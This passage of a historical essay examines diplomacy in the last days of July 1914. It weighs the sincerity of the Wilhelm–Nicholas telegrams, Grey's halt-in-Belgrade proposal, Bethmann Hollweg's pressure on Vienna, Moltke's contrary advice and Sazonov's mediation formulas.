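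Even in its correct form, the promise did not satisfy the Germans. When Pourtalès delivered the German demand that Russia stop mobilising, around midnight on 31 July, Sazonov cited the promise. He admitted that the Tsar was renouncing war only while there was a prospect of settling the Serbian question with Austria-Hungary. Pourtalès asked whether Russia would keep the peace if those talks failed, and Sazonov could not promise that it would. By his own account, Pourtalès replied that nobody could then blame Germany for refusing to let Russia get further ahead with its mobilisation.

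The objection was reasonable because Nicholas was offering to hold his troops still after they had assembled, whereas German planners worried about the days when they were assembling. A standstill might have covered both periods, but neither emperor proposed one for all the armies involved. Wilhelm asked Russia to stop measures against Austria-Hungary without offering to stop Austro-Hungarian measures, as Kautsky points out in discussing the official German demand.

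On 1 August Nicholas asked Wilhelm for the same guarantee he had given Wilhelm, that mobilisation would not mean war and that they would go on negotiating. He sent the telegram at 2 p.m., about an hour after Bethmann Hollweg's declaration of war had gone out to Pourtalès. In his reply that evening, Wilhelm demanded an immediate answer from the Russian government as "the only way to avoid endless misery". He did not mention the declaration, which Pourtalès handed to Sazonov at about 7 p.m. Russian time.

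### Were the telegrams sincere?

Historians between the wars tended to take the emperors at their word. In 1925, the American revisionist Harry Elmer Barnes treated the exchange as a sincere dialogue in which Nicholas all but admitted that he could not control his generals. Fay concluded in *The Origins of the World War* that none of the powers wanted a European war, which contributed to his reputation for being too kind to Germany. Žukas reports that Fay thought Wilhelm believed in his own mediation and was angry to discover that Russia had a five-day head start. Fay seems to have accepted Wilhelm's reading of the Tsar's telegram too readily. Luigi Albertini focused more on Nicholas, who he thought looked for a way out until the last days but was too weak to resist Sazonov and the army.

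In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer called Wilhelm's efforts a theatrical performance, staged to make Russia look like the aggressor. He argued that Bethmann Hollweg prepared the telegram of 30 July with its later use as a historical document in mind. Wilhelm's biographer John Röhl developed the argument. Gordon Martel takes a milder view, that the telegrams were both messages to St Petersburg and propaganda prepared in advance.

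There is good evidence for this view in Bethmann Hollweg's case. In the first telegram, Wilhelm told Nicholas that he was exerting his "utmost influence" on Austria-Hungary. According to the White Book, the text was ready at 10.45 p.m. on 28 July. Half an hour earlier, Bethmann Hollweg had instructed Tschirschky to avoid any impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria-Hungary back. The promise to the Tsar was therefore untrue when Wilhelm made it. On 30 July Bethmann Hollweg told Tschirschky that Wilhelm had agreed to mediate because a refusal would have raised suspicions that Germany wanted war. Bethmann Hollweg was trying to persuade Vienna at the time and may have chosen the argument to suit his audience, but he had written much the same about Grey's request three days earlier. In its declaration of war, Germany then accused Russia of mobilising without waiting for the result of Wilhelm's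 mediation.

The theatrical explanation fits Wilhelm much less well. His marginal notes, written for his own officials, read as though he thought his role was genuine. According to Kautsky, when Wilhelm learned on 29 July that Sazonov had again asked Britain to mediate, he complained that this was happening "in spite of the Tsar's appeal to me" and that he was being pushed aside. The Tsar's remark about the five days made him furious, but it would have pleased him if he had only been trying to manufacture evidence against Russia. Vanity explains part of his reaction, but he could still have wanted his mediation to succeed.

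Gerd Krumeich, a pupil of Fischer's, sees the first telegram as a turning point, when Germany began to consider restraining Austria-Hungary. He may be right that Germany was moving towards restraint, but its policy did not yet match the telegram's wording. Bethmann Hollweg did not put serious pressure on Vienna until the night of 29–30 July.

Other recent historians pay less attention to the emperors' feelings. Clark argues that both foreign ministries vetted and shaped the telegrams, which were signals between governments in the form of family letters. In his view, they could delay decisions but not change them. Thomas Otte similarly describes the correspondence as both private and political, with the monarchs mostly passing on their governments' policies. Sean McMeekin agrees that officials controlled the German side, but he blames the war mainly on the Russian leaders around Nicholas,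 who, he argues, were preparing for it while the Tsar sent messages of peace. William Mulligan is among those who largely omit the telegrams.

Clark's description suits the German telegrams better than the Russian ones. On 29 July Sazonov was asking Pourtalès for four-power mediation, while Nicholas proposed referring the dispute to The Hague. A foreign ministry that vetted the Tsar's messages carefully would probably have noticed the difference, and would have had good reason to cut the remark about the five days, which undermined assurances Russian generals had just given on their honour. Nicholas seems to have written at least some of his telegrams with little supervision.

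Nicholas's withdrawal of the mobilisation order is the best evidence of sincerity on either side. He acted against his advisers and took a military risk, and he gained no credit for it because he kept it from Wilhelm. McMeekin's criticism of the people around Nicholas is compatible with the Tsar's own sincerity.

Žukas takes a position between Fischer and the older view. He thinks both emperors genuinely tried to stop the crisis but had little power left, and that the telegrams mattered only because they briefly delayed Russian mobilisation. He also says that their publication caused a sensation in 1917, but the telegrams that the journalist Herman Bernstein published that year were an older series, from 1904–07. The 1914 telegrams had been in print since the first month of the war, in a version edited by the German government.

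## Grey's halt proposal and German pressure on Vienna, 29–31 July

### Grey's version of the halt

Grey had been counting on the ambassadors' conference and the direct talks, but by the afternoon of 29 July Germany had refused the conference and Sazonov considered the talks over. When Lichnowsky called at the Foreign Office, Grey accepted that it was too late to stop all military operations against Serbia and supposed that Austro-Hungarian troops would soon be in Belgrade. He suggested that Austria-Hungary could hold the territory it occupied until Serbia gave full satisfaction, if it promised to advance no further while the powers tried to mediate between it and Russia.

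Wilhelm had proposed a similar occupation the day before, but he had left Russia out and wanted to mediate alone. Grey made Russia one of the two parties and wanted the powers to mediate, though he told Lichnowsky that he would be just as pleased if Germany did it. He also wanted a promise to halt, whereas Bethmann Hollweg had requested only a statement of limited aims in telegram no. 323.

Grey did not say where the Austrian army should stop, how long the mediation might last or what would count as satisfaction. When he recommended the plan to Sazonov on 30 July, he added that Russia should suspend further military preparations if the other powers did the same.

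Bülow implies that Grey got the idea from Berlin, since Grey knew that Bethmann Hollweg had sent Vienna a proposal on 28 July. Goschen had reported that the chancellor was advising Austria-Hungary to say openly that it only wanted guarantees from Serbia, but the British government's printed version of his report does not mention Belgrade. Grey had also thought of something similar himself. On 24 July he told Paul Cambon that if Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia and Russia then mobilised, the four powers might persuade both to halt their advance during mediation. His record of the conversation is in the German edition of the British documents (Gooch (1926), *Die britischen amtlichen Dokumente über den Ursprung des Weltkrieges 1898-1914*).

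The proposal became vaguer on its way to Berlin. In Grey's record, Austria-Hungary was to state that it would not advance further. Lichnowsky reported Grey's view that a suitable basis for mediation would be for Austria-Hungary to occupy Belgrade or other places and then announce its conditions. This version implied the halt without stating it, so a government that did not want to stop could easily miss it.

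### The warning about British neutrality

In the same conversation Grey privately warned Lichnowsky that Britain could stand aside only as long as the war was confined to Austria-Hungary and Russia. If Germany and France were drawn in, the British government would have to decide quickly and could not stand aside for long. Grey said he did not want the friendly tone of their talks to mislead the ambassador. The warning was much clearer than anything he had told Germany before, but it was not a promise to fight, which the cabinet had not authorised.

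On the morning of 30 July, Wilhelm heard a stronger version from his naval staff, which said that Britain would immediately attack with its fleet if Germany made war on France. This infuriated him because his brother, Prince Henry of Prussia, had visited George V in London on 26 July and come away believing Britain meant to stay neutral. The king later remembered expressing only a hope that it would. Wilhelm wrote, in a note printed in *Vom Eintreffen der serbischen Antwortnote in Berlin bis zum Bekanntwerden der russischen*, that Grey had made the king look like a "double tongued liar".

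Lichnowsky's telegram reached Berlin at 9.12 p.m. on 29 July and still had to be deciphered. Late that evening, apparently before he had read it, Bethmann Hollweg sent for Goschen and made an offer for British neutrality. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012; first published 1969) describes the terms. If Germany won, it would take no European territory from France. It would respect the Netherlands, and it would guarantee Belgium's borders if Belgium did not side against Germany. The chancellor would not say what French actions might force the German army to do in Belgium, and he made no promise about French colonies. Sir Eyre Crowe commented that the proposals reflected discredit on the statesman who had made them.

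Jagow told Goschen the next morning that Bethmann Hollweg would not have made the offer if Lichnowsky's telegram had arrived a few hours earlier. This is believable, because the previous evening the chancellor was trying to secure British neutrality in a war with France, but before dawn he was telling Vienna to accept Grey's proposal.

### No. 395: accept mediation

Bethmann Hollweg sent Tschirschky a telegram from Berlin at 2.55 a.m. on 30 July, passing on Grey's proposal and adding a recommendation of his own (German Documents, no. 395). The blog post *July 30th 1914* (2014) gives the same time.

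He began by warning that if Austria-Hungary refused all mediation, Britain would fight against Germany in a general war, and Italy and Romania would probably not help. Germany and Austria-Hungary would then stand "two against four Great Powers", with Germany doing most of the fighting. The figure of four is correct only if Italy joined the other side, so he was either very pessimistic or exaggerating to persuade Berchtold.

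Bethmann Hollweg then argued that Austria-Hungary did not need a larger war, because occupying Belgrade or other places would sufficiently protect its prestige, the honour of its army and its claims against Serbia, and restore its strength in the Balkans and in relation to Russia. He "urgently and emphatically" asked the Austro-Hungarian government to consider accepting mediation on these honourable terms. Otherwise, he wrote, the two allies would bear an extremely heavy responsibility.

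This was a considerable change from no. 323. Bethmann Hollweg was now openly trying to restrain Austria-Hungary and asking it to accept mediation by other powers. The chronology *On This Day* describes Germany's messages to Vienna on 30 July as temporising, which is an unfair description of this one.

### No. 396: no world war through Vienna's carelessness

At about the same time, Bethmann Hollweg sent a second telegram, no. 396, about the direct talks. Pourtalès had reported Sazonov's complaint that Vienna would not exchange views with St Petersburg. Bethmann Hollweg wrote that Germany could not expect Austria-Hungary to negotiate with Serbia, with which it was at war, but that refusing to talk to Russia would be a serious mistake because it would practically invite Russia to intervene.

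Bethmann Hollweg then wrote that Germany was ready to do its duty under the alliance but refused to let Vienna draw it into a world conflagration "frivolously and without regard to our advice". This was the sharpest sentence Germany sent its ally during the crisis. He told Tschirschky to speak to Berchtold immediately and with great seriousness.

In the telegram, Bethmann Hollweg reaffirmed the alliance before he complained about his ally, so Berchtold could treat it as a rebuke. Bülow calls it a threat to withdraw German support, but Bethmann Hollweg did not say that Germany would stay out if Austria-Hungary refused a particular proposal and Russia then attacked.

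No. 396 nevertheless had some effect. Berchtold replied that there had been a misunderstanding. He said he had refused only to discuss the dispute with Serbia and was willing to talk to Russia about anything that directly concerned the two empires. He sent Szápáry new instructions, although the ambassador had already resumed his conversations with Sazonov on his own initiative. Berchtold also received Shebeko, the Russian ambassador, on 30 July. Shebeko found the conversation very friendly and thought that Austria-Hungary really wanted an understanding, but he reported that it would not stop its operations in Serbia until it had full satisfaction and serious guarantees.

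Berchtold had therefore agreed to talk to Russia while still refusing the halt that Grey and Bethmann Hollweg wanted. When Tschirschky presented the British proposal, Berchtold immediately told him that ending hostilities against Serbia was impossible, and that he would have to consult Franz Joseph and the other ministers about mediation. He and Conrad saw the emperor that afternoon. Franz Joseph agreed that the fighting must go on and approved Berchtold's plan to send an answer that sounded obliging but accepted nothing of substance.

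When Berchtold explained this decision to his colleagues the next day, he said that a friendly form would meet the German chancellor's wish not to snub "the government", presumably the British one. He apparently still thought that Germany was mostly pressing Vienna to be polite to London. This was how Szögyény had explained German policy on 27 July, and Bethmann Hollweg's two telegrams do not seem to have persuaded Berchtold that it had changed.

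### George V's telegram to Prince Henry

On 30 July Prince Henry telegraphed his cousin George V that Wilhelm was doing his utmost for peace, and asked him to keep France and Russia neutral. The king replied that evening with Grey's proposal. His government was suggesting that Russia and France suspend further military preparations if Austria-Hungary would be satisfied with occupying Belgrade and neighbouring Serbian territory as a hostage for a settlement of its demands. Other countries would also suspend their preparations in the meantime. He hoped Wilhelm would use his great influence to persuade Austria-Hungary to accept.

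The king's version was clearer than the one Lichnowsky had sent the day before. It limited the occupation to the neighbourhood of Belgrade and included the standstill. It also came from a monarch, which mattered to Wilhelm and Franz Joseph. But it arrived shortly after 11 p.m., and Vienna did not receive it until 31 July.

Wilhelm telegraphed Franz Joseph directly on the evening of 30 July to press for an early decision (German Documents, no. 437). Franz Joseph had made his decision several hours earlier.

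### No. 441 and its suspension

During the day Tschirschky spoke by telephone to Wilhelm von Stumm, a senior official in the German foreign ministry, who gathered that Vienna would probably refuse to give way at all. Bethmann Hollweg responded at 9 p.m. with telegram no. 441, in which he wrote that if Austria-Hungary rejected everything, and Grey's latest proposal in particular, it would hardly be possible any longer to blame Russia for a European war.

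Bethmann Hollweg explained that Germany had already asked Russia and France in a friendly way to stop their military measures, and could go further only by sending an ultimatum, which would mean war. It had therefore asked Grey to press Paris and St Petersburg, and Grey had just promised to do so. If Grey succeeded while Vienna refused all concessions, Austria-Hungary would have proved that it wanted war at any price, and Russia would be free of guilt. The German government would then be in an impossible position with its own people. Bethmann Hollweg urgently recommended that Austria-Hungary accept Grey's proposal, and told Tschirschky to speak to Berchtold and, if necessary, to Tisza.

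At 11.20 p.m. he told Tschirschky not to carry out the instruction for the time being (German Documents, no. 450). His office drafted an explanation, no. 451, but did not send it. According to the draft, the general staff had just reported that military preparations by Germany's neighbours, especially in the east, required a quick decision, or Germany would risk being surprised. The general staff also wanted to know as soon as possible what Vienna had decided, above all about military measures.

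Instead, the explanation sent from Berlin at 2.45 a.m. on 31 July (no. 464) gave George V's telegram as the reason for the suspension. Bethmann Hollweg sent Tschirschky the text to show Berchtold and asked for a definite Austro-Hungarian decision that day.

The general staff's report was probably the real reason. The king's telegram had arrived only minutes before the suspension, and it repeated the proposal that Bethmann Hollweg was asking Vienna to accept, which was an argument for pressing Vienna harder. Jarausch writes that the generals also demanded a deadline that evening for the decision on mobilisation, and that the chancellor reluctantly set it at noon the next day. He may have concluded that if war was only hours away, he could not risk a quarrel with his one reliable ally.

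The chancellor did not withdraw his recommendation. No. 395 remained in force, and the message with the king's telegram repeated the request in gentler terms. But Berchtold never received the warning that Vienna would take the blame for the war. Bülow quotes no. 441 almost as the climax of Germany's efforts for peace, but does not mention that the chancellor suspended it less than three hours after sending it.

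### Moltke's advice to Conrad

While Bethmann Hollweg was urging Berchtold to accept mediation, Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was sending Conrad the opposite advice. On the morning of 30 July, an Austro-Hungarian liaison officer in Berlin reported that Moltke still did not consider Russian mobilisation a reason for Germany to mobilise, and that he thought Austria-Hungary should wait for Russia to attack. News of further Russian preparations then changed Moltke's mind.

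In the afternoon Moltke told the Austro-Hungarian military attaché that the situation would become critical unless Austria-Hungary mobilised against Russia immediately. He said it should reject the renewed British attempt to keep the peace, because a European war was its last chance of survival, and that Germany would support it unconditionally. He also telegraphed Conrad directly, urging him to mobilise against Russia at once and saying that Germany would mobilise too. The telegram arrived early on 31 July. Rickard (2007), *30 July 1914*, a short chronology, summarises these messages as a confirmation of unreserved German support, but they also amounted to advice to refuse what the chancellor was recommending.

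Conrad took the messages to Berchtold on the morning of 31 July. According to Conrad's memoirs, Berchtold asked who was in charge in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann Hollweg. He had feared that Germany was weakening, and was relieved to hear otherwise from the chief of its General Staff. Shortly after noon, Franz Joseph's order for general mobilisation reached the war ministry.

Jarausch says that Moltke's telegram was unauthorised and ended the last hope of moderation. This probably overstates the telegram's effect, because Franz Joseph had decided the previous afternoon to continue the war against Serbia and had agreed that general mobilisation should follow on 1 August. Moltke's messages brought the order forward by a day and freed Berchtold from worrying about Bethmann Hollweg's warnings.

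Moltke's messages to Vienna weaken Bülow's defence of the German government. After the war the Allies suggested that the men with real power in Berlin might have sent Vienna private messages that contradicted the official telegrams. Bülow replied that there was no sign of any such messages, and that anyone who knew how little influence German soldiers had over policy before the war would smile at the idea. He published his book in 1922, and Conrad printed Moltke's messages the following year. They show that Vienna received two conflicting sets of German advice, but not that Bethmann Hollweg knew what Moltke was doing, so they do not prove that the chancellor was acting in bad faith.

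### A change of policy or a better case for war?

Bethmann Hollweg had two possible reasons to want Austria-Hungary to accept Grey's halt proposal. If Russia accepted it too, a European war might be avoided. If Russia refused, Germany could justify the war to its own public, and Britain might stay neutral. His pressure on Vienna therefore does not show which reason mattered more to him.

The chancellor's concern with blame was real. On 29 July, after a leading Social Democrat assured him that the party planned no strikes, he reminded Wilhelm that Russia must "ruthlessly be put into the wrong". He needed German workers to believe that they were defending their country. Blame was again his main argument in no. 441, although a European war was by then much closer. This weakens Bülow's account of the telegrams as a steady escalation ending in a threat to abandon Austria-Hungary, because the supposed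 threat was in no. 396, and eighteen hours later, in no. 441, the chancellor returned to an argument he had been using since 27 July.

But no. 395 went further than a government needed to go if it only wanted to look peaceful. In it, Bethmann Hollweg told Austria-Hungary that Germany expected to fight at a serious disadvantage, a dangerous admission to a partner whose courage he might need within days. He also said that occupying Belgrade would be enough, and so gave up the larger campaign against Serbia that he had still been protecting on 28 July. Bülow points out that the chancellor wrote or corrected nos. 396 and 441 in his own hand, which makes it less likely that they were routine messages for the record.

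On 30 July Bethmann Hollweg told the Prussian ministers that the government had lost control and "the landslide has begun", but that he would not give up trying to keep the peace until Vienna had rejected his advice. That evening he told the Bavarian envoy, Lerchenfeld, that he still did not despair of peace if Vienna agreed. Although he made both remarks to small official audiences, he was not necessarily being candid, since he also had a record to defend in front of his colleagues. But the remarks match what he was asking Vienna to do.

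Jarausch concludes that Bethmann Hollweg had taken a calculated risk on a local war, and began to press Vienna seriously as British intervention became more likely. His main new source was the diary of the chancellor's assistant, Kurt Riezler. It is less helpful here than for the weeks before, because Riezler took no notes at the height of the crisis. He summarised it two weeks later, when he blamed the Austrians, calling them "bureaucrats gone mad, stubborn and dumb". The chancellor's no. 395 is better evidence for Jarausch's view, because he wrote it within hours of receiving Grey's warning and put British hostility first in his argument.

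The change of policy on the night of 29–30 July therefore seems to have been real, though fear of Britain caused it. It was also limited, because Bethmann Hollweg wanted Austria-Hungary to stop at Belgrade but would not endanger the alliance to make it stop. He could have told Berchtold that Germany would not fight for anything beyond Belgrade. In 1918 he explained in conversation that once Germany had decided on a common policy with Austria-Hungary, "we could not desert her in such danger".

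That threat would have been powerful. Using Conrad's figures, Tisza had warned Franz Joseph that in a war against Russia, Serbia and Romania together, the Austro-Hungarian army might match the Russians facing it in the north, but could not hold off the Serbs for long or seriously resist the Romanians, who would open the road to Budapest and Vienna. With these prospects, Austria-Hungary depended heavily on Germany, as Franz Joseph acknowledged in his reply to Wilhelm on 31 July (German Documents, no. 482). He refused to let Russia's threatening attitude disrupt his army's action against Serbia, and said he had made his decisions certain that Germany's armed forces would stand by him.

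### The ministers meet in Vienna, 31 July

The joint ministers of Austria-Hungary and the prime ministers of its two halves met under Berchtold on 31 July to discuss the British proposal. Berchtold opened by reading a report on what Tschirschky had told him the day before. According to the report, Britain was considering four-power mediation at Russia's request, on condition that hostilities against Serbia ceased.

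This was not Grey's halt proposal, in which Grey accepted that it was too late to stop the fighting altogether and offered to let Austria-Hungary keep Belgrade as a pledge. Berchtold seems to have used an earlier message from London, which was much easier to reject. He must have known about the newer proposal, because he went on to argue against it.

Occupying Belgrade alone would be worthless, he said, mere "tinsel", even if Russia consented to it. Russia would appear as the saviour of Serbia and especially of its army, which would remain intact. Austria-Hungary would have to expect another Serbian attack in two or three years, under much worse conditions. He thought a campaign that brought only a gain in prestige would be entirely pointless.

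This argument ruled out any version of the halt, even one with a precise line on the map and a well-chosen mediator. In no. 395 Bethmann Hollweg had assumed that Austria-Hungary mainly wanted to recover its prestige.

Berchtold also distrusted the procedure because, in his experience, mediating powers always tried to reduce the conditions they passed on. He expected France, Britain and Italy all to take Russia's side now, and Lichnowsky, as Germany's representative, to offer very little support. He proposed a very polite answer based on three principles: the war against Serbia would continue, there would be no negotiation until Russia stopped mobilising, and Austria-Hungary's terms would have to be accepted in full.

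Tisza agreed that it would be disastrous to discuss the substance of the British proposal, but he suggested a cleverer reply. Austria-Hungary would declare itself willing in principle to consider mediation, provided that its operations against Serbia continued and Russia stopped its mobilisation. He saw no need to tell the powers yet about the "new demands" on Serbia. His phrase implies that Serbia could no longer have peace by accepting the original ultimatum.

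Count Stürgkh, the Austrian prime minister, supported Tisza's wording because he disliked the idea of a conference so much that he wanted to avoid even seeming to accept one. The finance minister, Leon Biliński, found the wording extremely skilful because its two conditions would gain time. He added that the public remembered the London conference of 1912–13 with horror and would revolt against another. The ministers adopted Tisza's proposal unanimously.

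The ministers spent much of the remaining time on what to offer Italy. The war minister reported that Wilhelm and Moltke had both stressed to the Austro-Hungarian attaché the importance of Italian help in the coming conflict. The ministers authorised Berchtold to promise Italy compensation if Austria-Hungary permanently occupied Serbian territory. If Italy fought as an ally, he could also discuss giving it the Albanian port of Valona. They were already planning for a European war, which suggests that they did not expect their answer to Grey to prevent one.

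Austria-Hungary's wartime defence of its policy, reproduced as the *Austro-Hungarian Red Book* (2015), is fairly open about its general attitude to mediation. One reason it gives for refusing Serbia more time is that an extension would have let other powers intervene on Serbia's behalf. During the war, readers could learn much less about German pressure on Vienna. The editors at His Majesty's Stationery Office complained in 1915 that the German government had published only one message between Berlin and Vienna from the crisis.

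### The answer that arrived on 1 August

Berchtold's reply to Germany followed Tisza's plan closely. He said that Austria-Hungary appreciated Britain's efforts for peace and, despite Russia's mobilisation, would gladly consider Grey's offer to mediate "between us and Serbia". He took it for granted that Austria-Hungary's military action against Serbia would continue for the present, and that Britain would persuade Russia to halt the mobilisation directed against Austria-Hungary. If Russia halted it, Austria-Hungary would immediately cancel its own defensive measures in Galicia.

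Each of these points differed from the halt proposal. Grey wanted to mediate between Austria-Hungary and Russia, but Berchtold accepted mediation between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Grey had asked Berchtold to stop his army, but Berchtold announced that it would continue its attack on Serbia. The promise about Galicia offered Russia something in return, but only if Russia stood its troops down while the attack continued. Sazonov had already objected to mediation of this kind on 28 July.

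Bülow is not consistent about this reply. In one passage he says that German efforts had produced a sufficient basis for agreement, and that peace would have survived if Russia had not mobilised against Germany. But he also writes that the Vienna government was determined to continue its operations under any circumstances, even at the risk of a world war, and that Berchtold may have deliberately answered a different proposal from the one Britain had made. The minutes of the meeting support his criticism of Vienna and make it hard to believe that an agreement was close.

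Berchtold did not send the reply to Berlin until 1 August, the day Germany declared war on Russia. Bülow found no further trace of it in the German or Austro-Hungarian files, and he thinks the German government probably did not know about it until Vienna published it. Berchtold sent copies to his ambassadors in London and St Petersburg for their personal information only. Mensdorff, the ambassador in London, used his copy anyway and persuaded Grey to telegraph St Petersburg about the Austro-Hungarian offer.

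## The last formulas, 30 July–1 August

### Sazonov's formula of 30 July

At 2 a.m. on 30 July Pourtalès called on Sazonov for the second time in twelve hours. He saw that war was coming and "completely broke down", according to Buchanan's report in the His Majesty's Stationery Office collection. He begged Sazonov for some suggestion he could telegraph to Berlin, and Sazonov wrote out a formula in French. If Austria-Hungary recognised that its conflict with Serbia had become a question of European interest, and declared itself ready to remove from the ultimatum the points that violated Serbia's sovereignty, Russia would "stop all military preparations".

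Pourtalès had asked whether Russia would be content with an Austro-Hungarian promise to respect Serbia's territory. Sazonov thought such a promise worthless, because Serbia could keep all its land and still become an Austrian vassal, as Bokhara in Central Asia had become a Russian one. He therefore made sovereignty the test, but did not say which Austro-Hungarian demands violated it. The fifth and sixth, on Austro-Hungarian officials working in Serbia, were the obvious candidates, but on 26 July he had also objected to the first, second and fourth.

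The formula did not require Austria-Hungary to halt its army. Two days earlier Sazonov had insisted that mediation was useless unless operations against Serbia stopped, but under this text Austria-Hungary could have gone on fighting if it softened its demands. He probably left the halt out by mistake, as he was writing in a hurry in the middle of the night. Later that day his ambassador in London, Benckendorff, reminded Grey of the condition that Austria-Hungary must not use any delay to crush Serbia.

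Russia offered more in this proposal than at any other point in the crisis. Only its partial mobilisation was in force then, and Sazonov was promising to stop it. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, even understood him to be offering demobilisation. Poincaré told the British ambassador in Paris that Austria-Hungary would only have to respect Serbian sovereignty and submit the demands Serbia had refused to an international discussion. Sazonov's text instead required Austria-Hungary to strike out those demands beforehand, which would have been harder for Vienna to accept.

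Jagow refused the formula the same day. He told the Russian ambassador in Berlin that he thought it impossible for Austria-Hungary to accept, according to the ambassador's telegram, printed in the Russian Government's Orange Book. The chronology *On This Day* says that Germany did not forward the formula to Vienna. Jagow was probably right that Vienna would refuse, since Berchtold had refused on 28 July to change a word of the ultimatum.

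Sazonov did not wait for Vienna's answer either. He told Buchanan that Russia would go ahead with general mobilisation if Austria-Hungary rejected the formula, but the order went out at 6 p.m., sixteen hours after he wrote the formula. He may have heard of Jagow's refusal by then, though he cannot have received one from Austria-Hungary.

### The revised formula of 31 July

Grey thought he could combine Sazonov's formula with his own halt proposal. On 30 July he suggested to Sazonov that the powers might examine how Serbia could fully satisfy Austria-Hungary without losing its sovereign rights or independence, if the Austro-Hungarian army stopped after occupying Belgrade. Vienna would not have to withdraw any demand in advance. Grey paired this with his request for a mutual pause in military preparations. He called the plan "a slender chance of preserving peace", but the only one he could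 suggest.

Sazonov told Buchanan on 31 July that he accepted the British changes, and he sent a new text to the other capitals. Under this text, Austria-Hungary would "stay the march of her troops on Servian territory", recognise the European character of the conflict, and let the great powers examine what satisfaction Serbia could give without harming its sovereignty and independence. In return, Russia would "maintain her waiting attitude".

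Sazonov had accepted only part of Grey's suggestion. A waiting attitude meant that Russian troops would not attack, as Nicholas was also promising Wilhelm that day, but they could keep assembling. Since Russia was now mobilising its whole army, Sazonov had dropped the suspension of military preparations, the part of Grey's plan that mattered most to Germany.

Sazonov also left out Belgrade. Grey would have let the Austro-Hungarian army take the city and stop there, but on 31 July it had not yet crossed the river. Read literally, Sazonov's text required the army to stop where it was, before it had taken Belgrade, the pledge that was supposed to satisfy Austria-Hungary. The phrase "on Servian territory" suggests that he expected troops to be there already and might have let them stay, but nobody had time to ask him.

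Bülow accuses Sazonov of sounding more conciliatory as the crisis went on while steadily raising his demands. This is half true of the two formulas. In the second, Sazonov no longer required Austria-Hungary to remove points from the ultimatum before talks began, which was a real concession, but he added the demand for a halt and withdrew the offer to stop mobilising.

Grey still thought the new text offered the best basis for negotiation and said so in a telegram to Berlin on 1 August. He added that he hoped no great power would begin hostilities before the others had considered it. Germany declared war on Russia that evening.

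### Vienna and St Petersburg keep talking

The direct talks between Russia and Austria-Hungary that had resumed on 30 July continued through both countries' general mobilisations. Shebeko had begun preparing to leave Vienna because of a rumour that Austria-Hungary would answer Russia's partial mobilisation with war. Instead, Berchtold told him that Austria-Hungary would have to mobilise too, but as a precaution and not as a threat. Berchtold did not object to further talks between Sazonov and Szápáry, but he did not say that they could be based on Serbia's reply.

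On 31 July Shebeko reported that he was still exchanging views with Berchtold and his colleagues. They all assured him that they had no hostile intentions towards Russia and wanted no Serbian territory, but insisted on giving Serbia a serious lesson. Count Forgách, an under-secretary in Berchtold's ministry, was equally friendly to Bunsen. Bunsen reminded him that Austria-Hungary and Russia had reached a compromise in the London negotiations over Albania's frontier, even though Russia had backed Serbia, but he could not get Forgách to suggest a similar one now.

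The talks went further in St Petersburg. According to a Russian note quoted by Bülow, Szápáry told Sazonov on 31 July that the Austro-Hungarian government was willing to discuss the contents of the ultimatum. Sazonov was pleased and said he would like the discussions held in London with the great powers taking part. Bülow concludes that Germany's efforts had produced a sufficient understanding and that only Russian mobilisation destroyed it.

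That interpretation reads too much into Sazonov's satisfaction. The German government gave Grey a narrower account of Szápáry's instructions, saying that he was to explain the ultimatum and discuss suggestions. This was not an offer to change the demands. Szápáry also brought no promise about the Austro-Hungarian army, and Sazonov's formula of the same day required a halt in Serbia. Austria-Hungary and Russia had agreed to discuss the demands, but they had not agreed on what would happen in Serbia during the talks.

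Late that evening the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Paris, Count Szécsen, hurried to the French foreign ministry with a similar message, that Austria-Hungary was ready to discuss its grievances against Serbia with the other powers. The official who received him replied that it was already very late and that events were carrying them all along. Szécsen also said that his government had promised Russia to respect Serbia's sovereign rights as well as its territory, and that Russia had deliberately ignored the promise. The Russian ambassador in Paris flatly denied this. Respect for Serbia's sovereignty was the main test in both of Sazonov's formulas, and on 31 July the two sides disagreed about whether Austria-Hungary had already promised it.

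### Grey's offer to drop Russia and France

On the morning of 31 July, apparently before he knew of Russia's general mobilisation, Grey made his last proposal to Germany. He thought the difficulty was that Austria-Hungary did not believe Serbia's assurances and Russia did not believe Austria-Hungary's. He therefore suggested that Britain, France, Germany and Italy promise Austria-Hungary that it would obtain full satisfaction of its demands on Serbia, as long as these did not impair Serbian sovereignty or territory, and promise Russia that they would prevent the demands from going that far. All the powers would suspend further military operations and preparations.

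Grey's earlier proposals had involved the four powers only as mediators. He now proposed that they also act as guarantors, responsible for making Serbia comply and for holding Austria-Hungary to a limit. He did not say how they would do either.

Grey told Lichnowsky that if Germany could put forward any reasonable proposal that showed it and Austria-Hungary were trying to keep the peace, he would support it in St Petersburg and Paris. If Russia and France rejected it unreasonably, the British government "would have nothing more to do with the consequences". Otherwise, he said, Britain would be drawn in if France became involved.

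This was the only time during the crisis that Grey offered to make British support for Russia and France depend on their behaviour. Bülow doubts that he meant it. But Grey repeated the offer in an official telegram to Goschen and authorised him to use it in Berlin, which would have been rash if he was bluffing. The offer was also consistent with the cabinet's decision that day to give France no pledge. However, Grey did not say what he would regard as reasonable. His record of that day's conversation with Paul Cambon mentions the warning he had given Lichnowsky about France, but not the offer that went with it.

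Goschen spent an hour urging Jagow to accept the four-power guarantee. *A Popular History of The Great War* prints Goschen's report, which London received early on 1 August. Jagow personally thought the plan deserved favourable consideration, but his government could not consider any proposal until Russia had answered the demand Germany had just sent.

### The German ultimatum to Russia

After learning of the Russian general mobilisation on 31 July, Germany proclaimed a state of imminent danger of war, the stage before its own mobilisation, and demanded that Russia begin to demobilise against both Germany and Austria-Hungary within twelve hours. Pourtalès delivered the demand at midnight, so the deadline was noon on 1 August. One telegram in the Orange Book gives the deadline as midnight on Saturday, but the Russian government's summary of events, in the same collection, gives midday.

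In its demand, Germany threatened to mobilise against Russia but did not mention war. Sazonov asked Pourtalès whether mobilisation was the same as war, and Pourtalès said that it was not, but that it was very near it. Russia had a quarter of the time Serbia had been given, and had to use it to reverse the mobilisation of the largest army in Europe. Germany offered Russia nothing in Serbia or Galicia in return.

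Goschen asked Jagow why Germany had made acceptance even harder by including the Austro-Hungarian front in its demand. Jagow answered that Russia could otherwise claim that its whole mobilisation was directed against Austria-Hungary. His worry about evasion was reasonable, but the demand ruled out the one retreat Nicholas might have managed, a return to partial mobilisation, which he had already ordered once, on 29 July.

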